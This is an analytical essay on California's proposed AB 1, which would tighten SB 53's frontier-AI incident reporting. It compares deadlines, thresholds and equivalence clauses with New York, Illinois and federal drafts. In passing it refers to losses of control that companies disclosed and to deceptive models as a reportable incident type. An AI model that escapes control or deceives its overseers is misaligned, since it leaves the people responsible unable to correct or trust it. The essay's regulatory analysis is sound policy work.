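California may soon replace New York as the state with the strictest deadline for reporting safety incidents. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 on December 7, 2026 to strengthen SB 53. According to her summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the bill would give developers 24 hours to report a critical safety incident, and one hour to tell an authority if lives were at imminent risk. It would also widen the list of incidents to cover the losses of control that companies disclosed voluntarily in the summer of 2026.

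The bill has strong support for such a new proposal. In *RTFB*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the Assembly's speaker is a co-author and California's attorney general is a sponsor. He expects the bill to pass in similar form. If the legislature passes it in 2027 on the ordinary schedule, it would take effect on January 1, 2028.

It is unclear whether AB 1 would keep the equivalence clause. The bill would make "various revisions and additions" to SB 53 and rename it, according to the official description that Mowshowitz quotes, which suggests lawmakers would keep the parts they did not need to change. But the clause is in the reporting section, which the bill would have to rewrite, and Bauer-Kahan's summary does not mention the clause. If lawmakers dropped it, every developer would have to report directly to California, even if Congress adopted an equally strict rule.

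If they kept the clause with its present test, a federal standard would have to match the new duties. The table is for a hypothetical federal rule that matches each state's law, including Illinois's audit requirement, in everything except the ordinary deadline.

| Federal deadline | California now | California under AB 1 | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | Qualifies | Fails | Fails | Fails |
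| 72 hours | Qualifies | Fails | Qualifies | Qualifies |
| 24 hours | Qualifies | Qualifies | Qualifies | Qualifies |

A federal rule that copied today's four kinds of incident would probably fail to qualify in California even with a 24-hour limit, because it would omit the incidents that AB 1 adds. A rule that allowed 24 hours in an emergency would probably also fail when California allowed only one hour.

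Tightening the state rule could also undo an earlier designation. Suppose Cal OES designated a 72-hour federal rule on October 1, 2027 and AB 1 took effect three months later. Cal OES would then have to revoke the designation, even though the federal rule had not changed.

Until Cal OES did so, companies on the federal route could keep reporting within 72 hours, while other companies had 24. Those on the federal route might also not have to report the newly added incidents, because deemed compliance would cover the whole reporting section. Lawmakers could prevent this by ending existing designations on the day AB 1 took effect, or by giving Cal OES a short deadline to review them.

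AB 1 would narrow the gap between California's and New York's ordinary deadlines from twelve days to two, though California's would become the shorter one. But the bill would also create differences between definitions that are now almost identical. It would lower the computing threshold for a frontier model to 10^25 operations, Mowshowitz reports, while New York and Illinois use 10^26. It would also define a large frontier developer by spending of more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, instead of by revenue. A well-funded laboratory with no revenue could therefore count as a large developer in California but not in the other two states.

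The equivalence clause would also cover a smaller share of California's law. Large developers would have to accept state-assigned evaluators inside the company, and all developers would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally. If the clause still applied only to incident reporting, developers could not meet those duties by complying with a federal standard instead.

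### Whether the shared wording is enough

The wording of the statutes is the best evidence that the states are converging. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and argues that they have effectively become a national compliance standard, since developers will offer their models in all three states. The amendment that aligned New York's law with California's took about three months to pass. *The new frontier*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, describes it as a rapid example of a "Sacramento Effect", the influence of California's laws on other states.

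Shared wording also makes it easier to write one federal rule that qualifies in all three states. A drafter can copy one list of four critical safety incidents and one 24-hour emergency rule, then add a 72-hour deadline and the audits needed for Illinois. If the states defined these incidents differently, a federal rule might have to combine all their definitions. The shared wording could become more useful as other states follow. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, finds the same core priorities in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and reports that a possible federal bill is drawing on the state laws.

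The equivalence clauses strengthen this effect a little, because a federal drafter can see from them what the states will compare. They also give companies a reason to lobby for a federal rule that matches the state laws, since such a rule could reduce duplicate reports without a dispute over preemption.

So far, however, federal drafters have only partly followed the states. They borrowed the most in the Great American AI Act draft, and Dunne notes that it would also require independent assessments, which might help it qualify in Illinois. But its 15-day deadline disqualifies it in both Illinois and New York, and its omission of deceptive models probably disqualifies it in California. The federal guidance of October 2026 did not use the states' list of incidents. Neither document shows that the clauses influenced federal drafters.

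AB 1 would make it harder for one federal standard to satisfy all three states, unless New York and Illinois changed their laws to match. A federal standard could still do so by adopting the strictest state requirement on every point, because each clause accepts federal rules stricter than the state's own. If AB 1 passed and California kept its clause, that standard would have to require reporting of a wider range of incidents within 24 hours, compared with 15 days in the June draft.
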